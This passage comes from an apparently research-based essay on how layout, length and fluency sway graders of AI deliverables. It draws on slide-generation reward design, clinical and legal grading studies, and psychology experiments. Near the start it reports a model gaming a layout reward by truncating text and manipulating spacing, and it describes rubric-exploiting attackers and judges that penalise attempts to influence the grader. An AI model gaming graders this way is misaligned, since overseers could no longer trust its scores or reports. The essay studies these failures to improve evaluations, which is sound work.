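Developers now train models directly on slides and reports. Layout suits this training because a program can measure it on every slide. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) describes a reward that averages five scores, for the slide's proportions, empty space, colliding elements, visual balance and readable fonts. None of these scores depends on whether the slide's content is true. That needn't be a problem if the content is already sound. *AeSlides* (2026) describes training a model that was already faithful to its content but weak on looks. The training mostly adjusted layout settings and left the text alone.

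But even a layout reward can damage content. The *GLM-5* technical report (2026) describes a model that learned to improve its slide scores by cutting off text that was too long and manipulating the spacing. The developers responded by measuring the slide as it appears on screen, which makes it harder to raise the score this way.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader reward for professional work. Beam is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and its training included producing reports, spreadsheets and presentations from a manager's instructions and a set of source files. A model judge with access to tools opens the finished files, checks calculations against the sources, and marks each item on a weighted rubric that covers content, structure, function and presentation. Some items subtract credit for undesirable output. The reward is 1 if the combined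 score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

The threshold limits the value of polish, since a deliverable that has already passed gains nothing from a better chart. Near the threshold, though, polish can make up for an error. If the pass mark were 80 out of 100 and the correct total in the charity's report were worth 15, a report with the wrong total but everything else right would pass with 85. To prevent this, the correct total would have to be worth more than 20 points or be required for a pass. Reflection weights items by their professional consequences, which helps if the weights are high enough.

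Reflection also describes several defences against work that satisfies the rubric without doing the job. Before training, it gives AI attackers the task and its rubric and asks them to earn credit through shortcuts. Other attackers see only the task, which helps to expose ambiguities and missing information. Two judges then assess the same files, one against the rubric and one against the purpose of the work. They should disagree about a well-presented report that meets every criterion but wouldn't help the manager, and Reflection treats such disagreements as a sign that the task needs repair. During training, another judge examines both the deliverable and how Beam produced it, and gives zero reward for unsupported sourcing, superficial box-ticking or attempts to influence the grader. Later audits check for tricks that this judge missed.

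These defences are sensible, and a judge that recalculates a total is much harder to mislead than one that only reads the summary. The strength of the judge also matters a great deal. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a weak judge, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credits at the start and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. In its account of Beam's training, Reflection doesn't report how often the integrity judge caught Beam cheating. Comparing two judges also fails when the same polished report misleads both, because they will agree and the task will go into training unchanged.

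## Clinicians and lawyers as blind graders: length, tone and accuracy

GDPval's graders gave a single verdict on each pair of deliverables, which doesn't show how much accuracy counted. Several studies in medicine and law are more informative because the researchers counted words, scored accuracy separately, or both. In the best-known study, from 2023, clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answers to physicians' answers that were a quarter as long. In a German study of the same generation of ChatGPT, clinicians chose the physicians' shorter answers nearly every time.

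### Long answers from ChatGPT, short ones from physicians

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer the public. They put each question to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and paired its answer with a physician's posted answer. They shuffled the answers and removed giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". Three graders from a team of five licensed health professionals then read each question and both answers, chose the better answer, and rated each answer's quality of information and empathy on a five-point scale.

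| Measure | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 585 verdicts in its favour | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Average length | 211 words | 52 words |
| Mean quality rating, out of 5 | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Less than acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Mean empathy rating, out of 5 | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so these figures are now useful mainly for showing how the graders behaved. A grader who compares a 211-word answer with a 52-word one may reward the longer answer because it looks thorough or because someone seems to have taken trouble over it. Ayers and colleagues concede that graders might have mistaken extra length for empathy.

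They also repeated the comparison with only the longer physician answers. ChatGPT won 71.4% of verdicts against physician answers above the median length, and 62.0% against the longest quarter. It stayed ahead, but its lead on the Bradley-Terry scale fell by more than 60%, from 1.30 against all physician answers to 0.92 against those above the median and 0.49 against the longest quarter.

The check shows that ChatGPT didn't win only because many physicians wrote just a line or two. It can't rule out an effect of length, because the longest quarter of physician answers started at just over 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168. The shrinking lead also doesn't measure how biased the graders were, because physicians who wrote more probably also said more and may have taken more care.

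One way to keep length from swaying the grades is to ask the chatbot for an answer about as long as the human's. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) did this in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, using ten exchanges from patient records. But they wanted to know whether people could tell the chatbot from the clinician, so their study doesn't show which answers clinicians would prefer at equal length.

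### What the extra words contained

The sample answers that Ayers and colleagues published contain both useful detail and padding. For a person who had splashed bleach in an eye, the physician recommended flushing it and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT recommended rinsing under a gentle stream for at least 15 minutes and listed symptoms that needed medical attention. A grader who rewarded those additions was rewarding substance. To a person who had swallowed a toothpick, though, ChatGPT wrote twice that serious harm was highly unlikely.

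ChatGPT also told that person that, without symptoms, it was safe to assume the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. The physician said only that it had probably reached the intestines. The graders gave ChatGPT's answer 4.67 for quality and the physician's 3.33, but these scores don't show that any grader considered whether the reassurance was justified. Ayers and colleagues treated accuracy as one part of the quality rating and of the overall preference, and they list the lack of a separate accuracy score among the study's limitations.

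Tone may have influenced some of the graders' preferences. On a question about a head injury, all three preferred ChatGPT's answer, even though their average rating for the quality of information was slightly higher for the physician's (4.67 against 4.33). They rated ChatGPT's answer much higher for empathy, at an average of 4.67 against 2.33. But on a question about a lingering cough, two of the three graders preferred the physician's answer, although ChatGPT's had higher average ratings for both quality and empathy. Each question had only three graders, so single cases like these are weak evidence.

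Tone and content are also hard to separate. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reports a replication with online participants, who again rated the chatbot's answers higher on quality and empathy. The researchers coded the answers and found that the chatbot offered more validation and praise for seeking help, but also more biomedical information. Participants gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot answers that the researchers had labelled as a physician's, which shows why blinding matters. These participants weren't clinicians, so the size of the effect may not carry over to expert graders.

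The physicians on Reddit were also a weak comparison, since a volunteer's quick reply to a stranger is not what most doctors would write for their own patient. In a study with newer models, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated answers to Reddit health questions in ten domains. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than 90% favourable ratings in nine domains, and GPT-5 did so in seven. Replies tagged as coming from physicians got at least 45% unfavourable ratings in nine. Those replies may have been poor in almost every respect, or their curtness may have lowered the assessors' ratings of everything else.

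### When clinicians preferred the shorter answer

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 against much stronger opponents. Hannover Medical School runs a service that answers questions about medicines, nearly all from physicians asking about particular patients. The staff typically spend 30 to 120 minutes on an answer, and a senior physician approves it. The researchers took 70 consecutive questions from 2023 and had three physicians compare the service's answers with ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's answers were again longer, with a median of 186 words against 77.

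| Grader | Preferred the service's answer | Service's answers with factual errors | ChatGPT's answers with factual errors | Median score for information, service / ChatGPT | Median score for language, service / ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident, 1 year's experience | 98.6% | 5.7% | 45.7% | 5 / 2 | 5 / 4 |
| Resident, 4 years' experience | 97.1% | 7.1% | 32.9% | 5 / 2 | 5 / 5 |
| Specialist, 23 years' experience | 100% | 17.1% | 55.7% | 5 / 2 | 4 / 3 |

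ChatGPT's fluency didn't hide its faults. The resident with four years' experience gave both sets of answers the top median score for language, yet rated their information three points apart. If good prose had created a strong halo effect, the scores for information should have been closer. Some errors were also hard for a clinician to miss, such as ChatGPT's description of Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller.

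The graders didn't all report the same errors. The specialist reported factual errors in 39 of ChatGPT's answers and the more experienced resident in only 23. Part of that gap may reflect stricter standards, because some graders counted omissions as errors, but the resident probably also missed some errors. All three still reached nearly the same verdicts, which is possible because a grader can reject a bad answer without finding every mistake in it.

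Blinding failed almost completely in this study. The graders identified the AI answer in 98.6% to 100% of cases, so distrust of AI could have lowered ChatGPT's scores. They were also co-authors of the paper, as in the study by Ayers and colleagues. The researchers' definition of good information included parsimony, the absence of irrelevant or redundant material, so padding counted against an answer by design. They also entered the questions in German, which may have put the model at a disadvantage.

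Even so, a general taste for long answers can't easily explain both studies. The model was of the same generation and wrote the longer answers both times, but clinicians preferred its answers to questions from the public and rejected its answers to difficult questions from other physicians. The studies differed in how difficult the questions were and how good the competing answers were.

### Summaries, where shorter can be better

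A summary is meant to be short, so that the reader can avoid reading the whole record. A Dutch hospital's AI tool wrote discharge summaries that averaged 124 words, while physicians' averaged 204. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026) reports that the AI versions scored higher on conciseness (a median of 5.0 against 4.5) and lower on completeness (4.5 against 5.0). Correctness didn't differ significantly, and the median total was 14.0 out of 15 for both. The total gives conciseness and completeness equal weight, though a family doctor who needs to know about a stopped medicine might well care more about completeness.

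In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, clinicians agreed that a summary was free of superfluous information 91.9% of the time when a clinician had written it and 40.5% of the time when AI had. Yet they rated the AI summaries better at including everything important, and more of them said they would accept the AI versions without edits. These clinicians noticed the padding and accepted it for the sake of completeness, so their preference reflects what they valued rather than a misjudgement.

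Clinicians can also rate a text well for style but poorly for accuracy. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (2026), 15 surgeons made 150 assessments of AI-written accounts of patients' hospital stays. Their average scores out of 5 were 3.93 for conciseness, 3.75 for readability and 3.56 for correctness. The correctness scores varied most, and 35 of them were a 1 or a 2. The researchers initially attributed most of these low scores to wrong dates after surgery. Readable text evidently didn't stop the surgeons from objecting to what looked like an error.

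### HealthBench and the price of length

Some scoring scales give long answers an advantage even when the graders don't prefer them. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* (2026), which tested chatbots on questions about weight-loss surgery, 426 of 560 chatbot answers got the top mark. That mark required an answer to be both accurate and comprehensive, so a surgeon's correct but brief answer could not get it. The chatbots scored above the human experts on both accuracy and completeness, but this scale makes it hard to tell how much of their lead came from covering more.

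HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health conversations, has a similar problem. Physicians write a rubric for each conversation, giving each criterion a weight, and a model judge marks which criteria an answer meets. The score is

score = (sum of the weights of criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

Some criteria subtract points for things an answer should not do. An extra sentence can add points by meeting another criterion, and loses them only if it meets a negative one. HealthBench Professional, a newer version with 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing an assistant for clinicians, defines an additional score that adjusts for length. Some evaluations, such as *InclusionMed* (2026), now use this length-adjusted score as their main figure.

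The choice of score can reverse a ranking. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, Heo, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a medical model. One was scored on the sum of credits for each rubric criterion it met, and the other on a single overall mark from a judge who had read the whole rubric. After 200 training steps, the version with separate credits wrote answers about twice as long. The researchers tested both on HealthBench Professional and on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from the original HealthBench.

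| How the model earned reward | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, length-adjusted | Hard, unadjusted | Hard, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credit for each criterion | 68.30 | 44.57 | 56.19 | 3.82 |
| One overall mark | 64.07 | 53.45 | 50.50 | 31.94 |

Separate credits look about 4 points better on Professional and 6 points better on Hard without the adjustment, but about 9 and 28 points worse with it. Model judges gave these scores, so they don't show which answers physicians would prefer. Still, anyone who quotes a HealthBench score without saying whether it is adjusted leaves out something important.

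The adjusted score isn't necessarily fairer, because the longer answers met more of the criteria that physicians had decided mattered. A length penalty sets how many points a reader should be willing to give up for a shorter answer, and the right number depends on the reader. A clinician between appointments may want three lines, while a worried parent at night may want a page. Heo and colleagues applied a penalty designed for clinicians' questions to HealthBench Hard, which also includes conversations with the public, and it removed nearly all of one version's score. Statistical control for style instead bases its adjustment on graders' own choices.

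### Legal work: better form, mixed accuracy

Lawyers' assessments allow a more direct comparison of form and accuracy, because one research group had graders score the two separately. In an earlier trial, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found that GPT-4 greatly increased speed but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) then tested two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial first released in March 2025. One was o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources and bases its answers on them.

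The participants were 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Each did six tasks that a junior lawyer might get, including a client email, a legal memo, a non-disclosure agreement and a motion to a court. The researchers randomly assigned each student o1-preview for two tasks, Vincent for two and no AI for two. The graders worked blind. Their five criteria were accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*).

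Both tools raised overall quality in four of the six tasks, by roughly 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). The gains came mainly from clarity, organisation and professionalism. o1-preview also improved the students' analysis in three of the six tasks, so its benefit went beyond presentation.

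Neither tool produced consistent, statistically significant improvements in accuracy, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, and Vincent lowered accuracy in one task. However, o1-preview did improve accuracy when students analyzed a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. That task required students to focus on a single document that the researchers had supplied.

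This result is good evidence against a strong halo effect. The graders found the AI-assisted work clearer and better organised but did not consistently rate it more accurate. A weaker halo could still have hidden a small fall in accuracy. The gains in overall quality are also weak evidence about accuracy, because form would make up three fifths of the overall score if it were a plain average of the five criteria.

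The researchers also counted hallucinations, such as invented cases and facts. They found 11 in the work done with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent and 4 without AI. o1-preview had the most even though it improved overall quality more than Vincent did. Hallucinations were uncommon in all three groups, which each contained 254 assignments if every student finished. The difference between 11 and 4 could also be due to chance, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time if the tool made no difference.

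Newer AI products have done better on accuracy. In October 2025, Vals AI (2025) published a comparison of how several AI products and a group of lawyers answered legal questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Every product beat the lawyers on all three criteria, including accuracy, so better presentation can't fully explain the products' lead.

### When AI revision made good memos worse

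Revising work with AI doesn't always raise its score. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, an April 2026 paper covered by TaxProf Blog, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz had about 100 Minnesota law students write a memo without AI and then revise it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The revisions improved the weaker memos but made the strongest ones worse.

Schwarcz offered an explicitly speculative explanation on the American Arbitration Association's podcast episode *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* The students had about 20 minutes for the revision, at the end of an intensive three-hour session. Schwarcz suspects that they were tired and deferred to the AI as it changed their wording, made precise sentences ambiguous and added repetition. If so, the graders noticed that the writing had become worse and preferred the students' own versions.

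Chance may explain part of the pattern. A memo that gets a very high mark has often had some luck in the marking, so a second mark will tend to be lower even if the memo hasn't changed. The lowest-marked memos will tend to rise for the same reason. The trial had no comparison group that revised without AI, so it couldn't measure how much of the fall was due to Gemini.

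## Why good presentation makes content seem better: experiments from psychology

One of the Hannover clinicians gave ChatGPT top marks for language but poor marks for information, so good writing doesn't always improve a grader's view of the content. For about a century, psychologists have studied when it does. Most of their experiments predate AI-written documents, but they can hold the content fixed, which comparisons of AI work rarely do.

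### The halo effect

The halo effect, in which one good impression influences other judgments, can start with an overall opinion of the work. Suppose a grader opens a slide deck, likes the design and thinks "this is good work". Later, the grader has to score whether the analysis is sound. Going back through it would take effort, so the grader bases the score on that overall opinion instead.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920, after finding that people who rated others on separate qualities tended to give each person similar ratings on all of them. That pattern doesn't prove a mistake, because good qualities may go together. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, avoided this problem by filming two interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. The 118 undergraduates in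 the study found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing if they saw the warm version and irritating if they saw the cold one.

The students didn't know this had happened. Those who saw the cold interview thought his irritating traits had caused their dislike of him, rather than the reverse. A grader could make the same mistake when writing reasons for a verdict.

Landy and Sigall (1974) had 60 male students rate a good or a poor essay. The essay came with a photograph of its supposed author, either an attractive or an unattractive woman, or with no photograph. The attractive author got better marks, and the photograph mattered more when the essay was poor. If layout worked the same way, polish would help poor work the most, but a small study of men's responses to photographs of women is weak evidence for that.

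*Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) gives a broader estimate by pooling 20 studies with 1,935 graders. In each study, graders learned something about a student that was irrelevant to the work, such as looks, ethnicity or earlier marks. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move a paper from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. This figure combines halo effects with prejudice. Blind grading removes most information of this kind, but graders still see the layout.

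### When ease of reading passes for truth

Processing fluency is the felt ease of a mental task such as reading. Reber and Greifeneder (2017), in *Processing Fluency in Education*, explain how it can affect judgment. Clear text is easy to read, and the reader notices the ease but not its source. If the reader then has to decide whether a claim is true, the ease makes it seem more likely to be true. Relying on ease is often sensible, because familiar claims are easier to process and are often true, but it misleads readers when the ease comes from the typeface.

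Reber and Schwarz (1999) changed only the contrast between the text and its background, and found that readers were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easier to see. Song and Schwarz (2010) give the example of a statement that a particular town is in Chile. Most readers have little besides ease of reading to help them judge such a claim, whereas an expert grader usually has source files and relevant knowledge.

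Ease of reading can also affect what readers think of the author. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, ran five experiments on Stanford undergraduates. In the first, the students decided whether to admit an applicant to graduate study and rated their decision from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance). The other scores in the table are ratings of the author's intelligence out of 7.

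| What differed between the versions | Students | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original words, or the longest synonyms in a thesaurus | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Simpler or more complex translation of Descartes, author named | 39 in both Descartes rows | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| The same translations, author not named | | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Sociology abstract with its long words shortened, or the original | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
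| Plain font, or a hard-to-read one | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| Normal printing, or a printer low on toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The harder-to-read version did worse, except when the difficulty came from low printer toner, in which case it did better. Oppenheimer suggests that the students could see that the printer caused the difficulty and overcorrected for it. On this account, fluency sways people only when they don't realise that its source is irrelevant.

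The evidence is less solid than the paper suggests. Oppenheimer reports all of these effects as statistically significant, but the printed test statistics for the main comparisons in the first four experiments give two-sided p-values between 0.05 and 0.10, just short of the usual standard. Four results in the same direction are more convincing together than any one of them, but the evidence for the reversal comes from only 27 students.

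### The same essay with a different mark

Teachers who mark essays are closer to expert graders than students who rate an author's intelligence are. *On Writing Legibly* (Greifeneder and colleagues, 2010) reports three experiments in which essays got better evaluations when the handwriting was more legible, and links the difference to fluency. Reber and Greifeneder report that the bias shrank when graders learned that fluency might affect their judgment.

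Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, pooled experiments from 17 papers on how presentation affects marks. Researchers typically took a student's paper, made versions with the same content, and gave them to teachers, trainee teachers, graduate students or college instructors. To compare the results with win rates, an effect of d standard deviations can be converted into

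P(a mark for the favoured version is higher) = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the chance that a randomly chosen mark from the favoured group beats one from the other group, if marks follow a bell curve.

| Disadvantaged version | Experiments | Effect on the mark, in standard deviations | Chance that the favoured version gets the higher mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting, school essays | 5 | −1.03 | 77% |
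| Poor handwriting, college essays | 4 | −0.39 | 61% |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 | 65% |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 | 61% |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 | 63% |

These are large effects. A 65% chance of winning is worth about 110 Elo points, so grammar alone could visibly separate two competitors on a leaderboard. Current AI models rarely misspell words, so spelling is unlikely to decide a comparison between two of them, but a human professional could lose a comparison with an AI because of spelling mistakes.

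In most of the handwriting, spelling and grammar experiments, graders were scoring the quality of the content, so they weren't simply giving marks for neatness. But most graders had no training in scoring the papers, and part of the handwriting effect may come from words they struggled to read. The handwriting results also vary a lot between experiments. In one that Graham and colleagues cite, legibility didn't influence graders whose own handwriting was messy.

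Ease of reading alone does not easily explain why graders marked typed text lower than the same words in handwriting, since typed text is easier to read. Graham and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Arnold and colleagues, who suggested that graders expect typed work to be fully edited. The graders in that study also seemed to give handwritten work the benefit of the doubt and mentally fill in its gaps. A polished AI report might likewise get lower marks if its polish leads a grader to expect no mistakes.

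Presentation may affect marks partly because teachers think some aspects of it should count. Klein and Taub (2005), in *The effect of variations in handwriting and print on evaluation*, gave 53 teachers compositions that impartial experts had marked at 80%. They varied the legibility and the writing tool, and decorated some of the papers with colour or underlining. Only the features that the teachers thought fair and relevant affected their marks. A teacher who marks down illegible work on principle is applying a standard, even if the exam board would prefer a different one.

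Training can help if it addresses the bias directly. In one experiment on typed essays, Russell and Tao gave graders extra training on top of three hours with the rubric. The graders learned about earlier research on presentation, practised on sample papers and kept a mental count of the errors they saw. The effect fell to −0.03, almost zero. Ordinary rubric training hadn't removed the effect in any of the studies Graham and colleagues reviewed. In an earlier trial, Powers and colleagues (1994) combined extra training with double spacing, which reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

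### Dr. Fox and the meaningless equation

Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly ran the best-known experiment on professionals in 1973. Their hypothesis, as Knight (1977) describes it in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, was that a sufficiently impressive lecture can leave experienced students satisfied that they have learned, even when the content is meaningless. They hired a distinguished-looking actor, gave him a false biography as "Dr. Fox", and had him speak on mathematical game theory in the education of physicians.

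According to Armstrong (1980), the talk lasted an hour, with half an hour for discussion, and consisted of double talk, contradictions, false logic and irrelevant humour. The 55 listeners included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. They found the talk clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense.

The study has serious weaknesses. No comparison group heard a lecture with real content, and most of the questionnaire was about delivery, such as whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject. A commenter in the online discussion *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* pointed out that a listener could honestly rate a nonsensical talk well on most of the questions, and that none of them were about whether the listener had understood it. One listener complained in writing that the presentation was too intellectual, which may have been a polite way of admitting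 confusion.

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several groups of students. The students again rated the lecture highly and said they had enjoyed it, but when asked directly, they said they didn't believe they had learned anything. FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, part of a public record of replications, lists this as the only replication attempt and its outcome as mixed.

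Marsh and Ware (1981), in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, reanalysed two other experiments that varied both how lively a lecture was and how much material it covered. When students had incentives like those in a real class, a lively delivery affected only their ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, while the amount of content affected their ratings of the lecturer's knowledge. A halo effect would also have raised the lively lecturer's ratings for knowledge. This is encouraging for benchmarks that ask for separate scores, provided their graders have a reason to attend to the content.

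*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) used a task closer to judging documents. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each rated the abstracts of two published papers from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among foragers, and the other was about how a prison record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random, introducing a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and giving an equation. The sentence was adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

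| Field of degree | Participants | Average change in rating with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The overall gain was about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it came from people outside mathematics and science. General experience didn't protect them, since those who had read more than 100 research reports were swayed at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training can't evaluate the equation, but the experiment didn't test this. Participants also had only a short abstract to judge from, so someone who trusted the extra sentence would conclude that the researchers had built a model as well as collected data, and might reasonably rate the work higher.

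An equation makes an abstract harder to read, so fluency would predict a lower rating. Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025) describes a similar conflict in experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and a doctoral student. Jargon made explanations harder to understand, but it could also make a poor explanation seem better at first glance by hiding circular reasoning. Readers may blame the author for difficulty that seems needless but themselves when they take it for expertise, which would reconcile these results with Oppenheimer's. None of these studies tested this directly.

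### Valuing a company by its annual report

Annual reports are professional documents with money at stake, and much of their important content is figures. Townsend and Shu (2010) ran three studies of hypothetical investment decisions. In one, according to the Gondola Project's blog post *What Does Your Report Say?* (2011), students saw the first three pages of two reports with identical financial information and priced the shares of the company with the more attractive report almost 70% higher. The post says experienced investors were also influenced.

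Students with only three pages to go on may rely on design far more than an analyst would. Townsend and Shu found the effect in only some situations, and it changed when they drew attention to the influence of design. They also note that financial decision-makers say they don't consider appearance.

Design seems to matter more when the figures are unclear. In an earlier study, described in the University of Michigan's *Attractive annual reports may help struggling companies lure investors* (2002), shareholders with clear financial information used it regardless of how the report looked, but layout and images affected their choices when the figures were missing or confusing. This suggests that polish is most likely to mislead expert graders when the quality of the work is hard to judge, as with a strategy memo, and less likely to when they can check a clear total against a source.

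Data from real markets is weaker evidence about cause. George Mason University's *Unpacking the Graphic Content of Annual Reports* (2022) describes an analysis of 1,322 companies from 1994 to 2019 that looked at reports where the ratio of graphics to words rose suddenly. The researchers found market benefits from visual presentation. But a company may add graphics because it has strengths that its accounts don't yet show, and investors who respond to the graphics would then be responding to real information.

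### Effects that failed in later tests

Several of the most quoted findings about presentation have replicated poorly. McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that readers rated the reasoning in a science article higher when the article included a brain image. In ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, Michael and colleagues (2013) found that a brain image had little or no influence on whether readers agreed with an article.

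Tal and Wansink (2014) reported that people were more likely to believe a drug worked when its description came with a chart that added no information. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) tried to replicate this four times, with 623 participants in all. The chart didn't make the text more persuasive, and sometimes made it less so. It did seem to help people understand the drug's effect slightly better.

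Hard-to-read fonts were supposed to make people slow down and think. Alter and colleagues (2007) found that people did better on problems with a tempting wrong answer when the font was hard to read. Reber and Greifeneder note that later studies reproduced this only in selected groups or not at all. In *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017) tested whether such fonts make people less sensitive to how a choice is worded. They found no reliable effect in a laboratory with 158 participants, but did find one in a larger sample. These results are too mixed for an organiser to rely on removing formatting to make graders more careful.

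The effects on essay marks have the strongest support. Separate teams found them over several decades, with experienced teachers among the graders, and nearly every experiment found effects in the same direction. The meaningless-equation result comes from one online sample and needs to be replicated. Adding a single decoration to a text seems to do little, whereas errors and bad handwriting throughout a text lower marks fairly reliably.

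### What expertise changes

People who know a subject can check a claim against what they know, so they have less need to rely on a feeling of ease or a general impression. Eriksson's results for mathematicians and scientists fit this explanation, as does a study by Weisberg and colleagues (2008) that Eriksson cites. In that study, adding irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts, but neuroscience experts rated those explanations no higher, and sometimes lower.

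Reber and Greifeneder describe a similar result from an experiment in which students ran on the spot for either 15 seconds or two minutes and then judged how well they had done. Students who rarely exercised rated themselves higher after the short run, which had felt easier. The length of the run made no significant difference for students who exercised regularly, presumably because they had better grounds for judging themselves than how hard it had felt.

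This protection covers only what the expert knows. The psychiatrists who heard Dr. Fox were experts, but not in game theory. Many deliverables also require knowledge outside the expert's field, as when a lawyer has to assess a damages claim that depends on a spreadsheet. Expertise also changes what people find easy to read. Oppenheimer points out that specialists read their own jargon fluently and might take plain language as a sign that the author is an outsider.

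Even graders who know enough to check a report need time to do it. Suppose a report contains 40 figures and each takes three minutes to trace to its source. Checking them all takes two hours. A grader with half an hour can check ten, so if one figure is wrong and the grader picks at random, the chance of catching it is 25%. A good accountant will do better by going straight to the figures that look implausible, but will still have to take the rest on trust, and may trust an attractive, fluent report more than they should. Researchers test whether this happens with expert graders by planting errors in AI answers.

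Time may also affect how well graders correct for their own reactions. Oppenheimer mentions then-unpublished work in which people under time pressure corrected for an irrelevant source of difficulty only when it was very obvious, while motivated people needed much less prompting. GDPval's graders, who spent over an hour on the average comparison, were better placed to make such corrections than someone who clicks quickly through chatbot answers.

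### Why length needs a separate explanation

The clinicians in the study by Ayers and colleagues strongly preferred ChatGPT's answers to the physicians', even though ChatGPT's were four times as long. Ease of reading alone doesn't explain this, because longer documents take more work to read. Part of the explanation could be that graders take length as a sign of thoroughness, reasonably assuming that someone who wrote more also covered more. If two documents have the same substance, graders who favor ease of reading should prefer the shorter one, while graders who take length as a sign of thoroughness should prefer the longer one.

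| Change to the document | If graders go by ease of reading | If graders take length for thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| Add paragraphs that repeat earlier points | Lower mark | Higher mark |
| Cut repetition | Higher mark | Lower mark |
| Replace long words with short ones | Higher mark | Little change |
| Add headings and white space | Higher mark | Little change, unless the document looks longer |

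Giving graders more time wouldn't distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict that padding works better on graders who skim. Someone who glances at a 30-page report sees how long it is without the effort of reading it, while someone who reads every page makes that effort and may notice that page 20 repeats page 4. A document can also benefit from both shortcuts at once. If a long report opens with a clear one-page summary, a grader who stops there has an easy read, and the remaining pages look like proof of diligence.

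Existing comparisons of long and short answers can't show whether length alone affects ratings, because the longer answers usually contained more information. A proper test would have clinicians compare a physician's short answer with a version four times as long that adds no advice.

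## Answers with planted errors: do graders notice?

A researcher who plants an error in an answer knows what is wrong with it before anyone grades it. If the mark doesn't fall, graders either missed the error or didn't mind it. Wu and Aji (2023) ran an experiment of this kind in *Style Over Substance* and reported that graders rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. The results support this for the study's crowd workers, but not for the 20 people whom Wu and Aji call experts.

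### Twelve versions of every answer

Wu and Aji took 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, from a published set for testing chatbots. They left out mathematics, coding and creative writing so that anyone could judge the answers. GPT-4 wrote twelve versions of each answer, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand. Of the six versions with about 100 words, one was correct, three contained factual errors of increasing seriousness, one had spelling mistakes and one had bad grammar. The other six followed the same pattern in about 50 words.

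Most of the minor factual errors were invented names or wrong numbers, while the major ones were false facts and bad advice. The answer about stress with minor errors recommended ten hours' sleep and meditation with a made-up professional called John Zen. The version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Graders can reject Floga without checking a source, but few would look up John Zen, and some might not care whether he exists.

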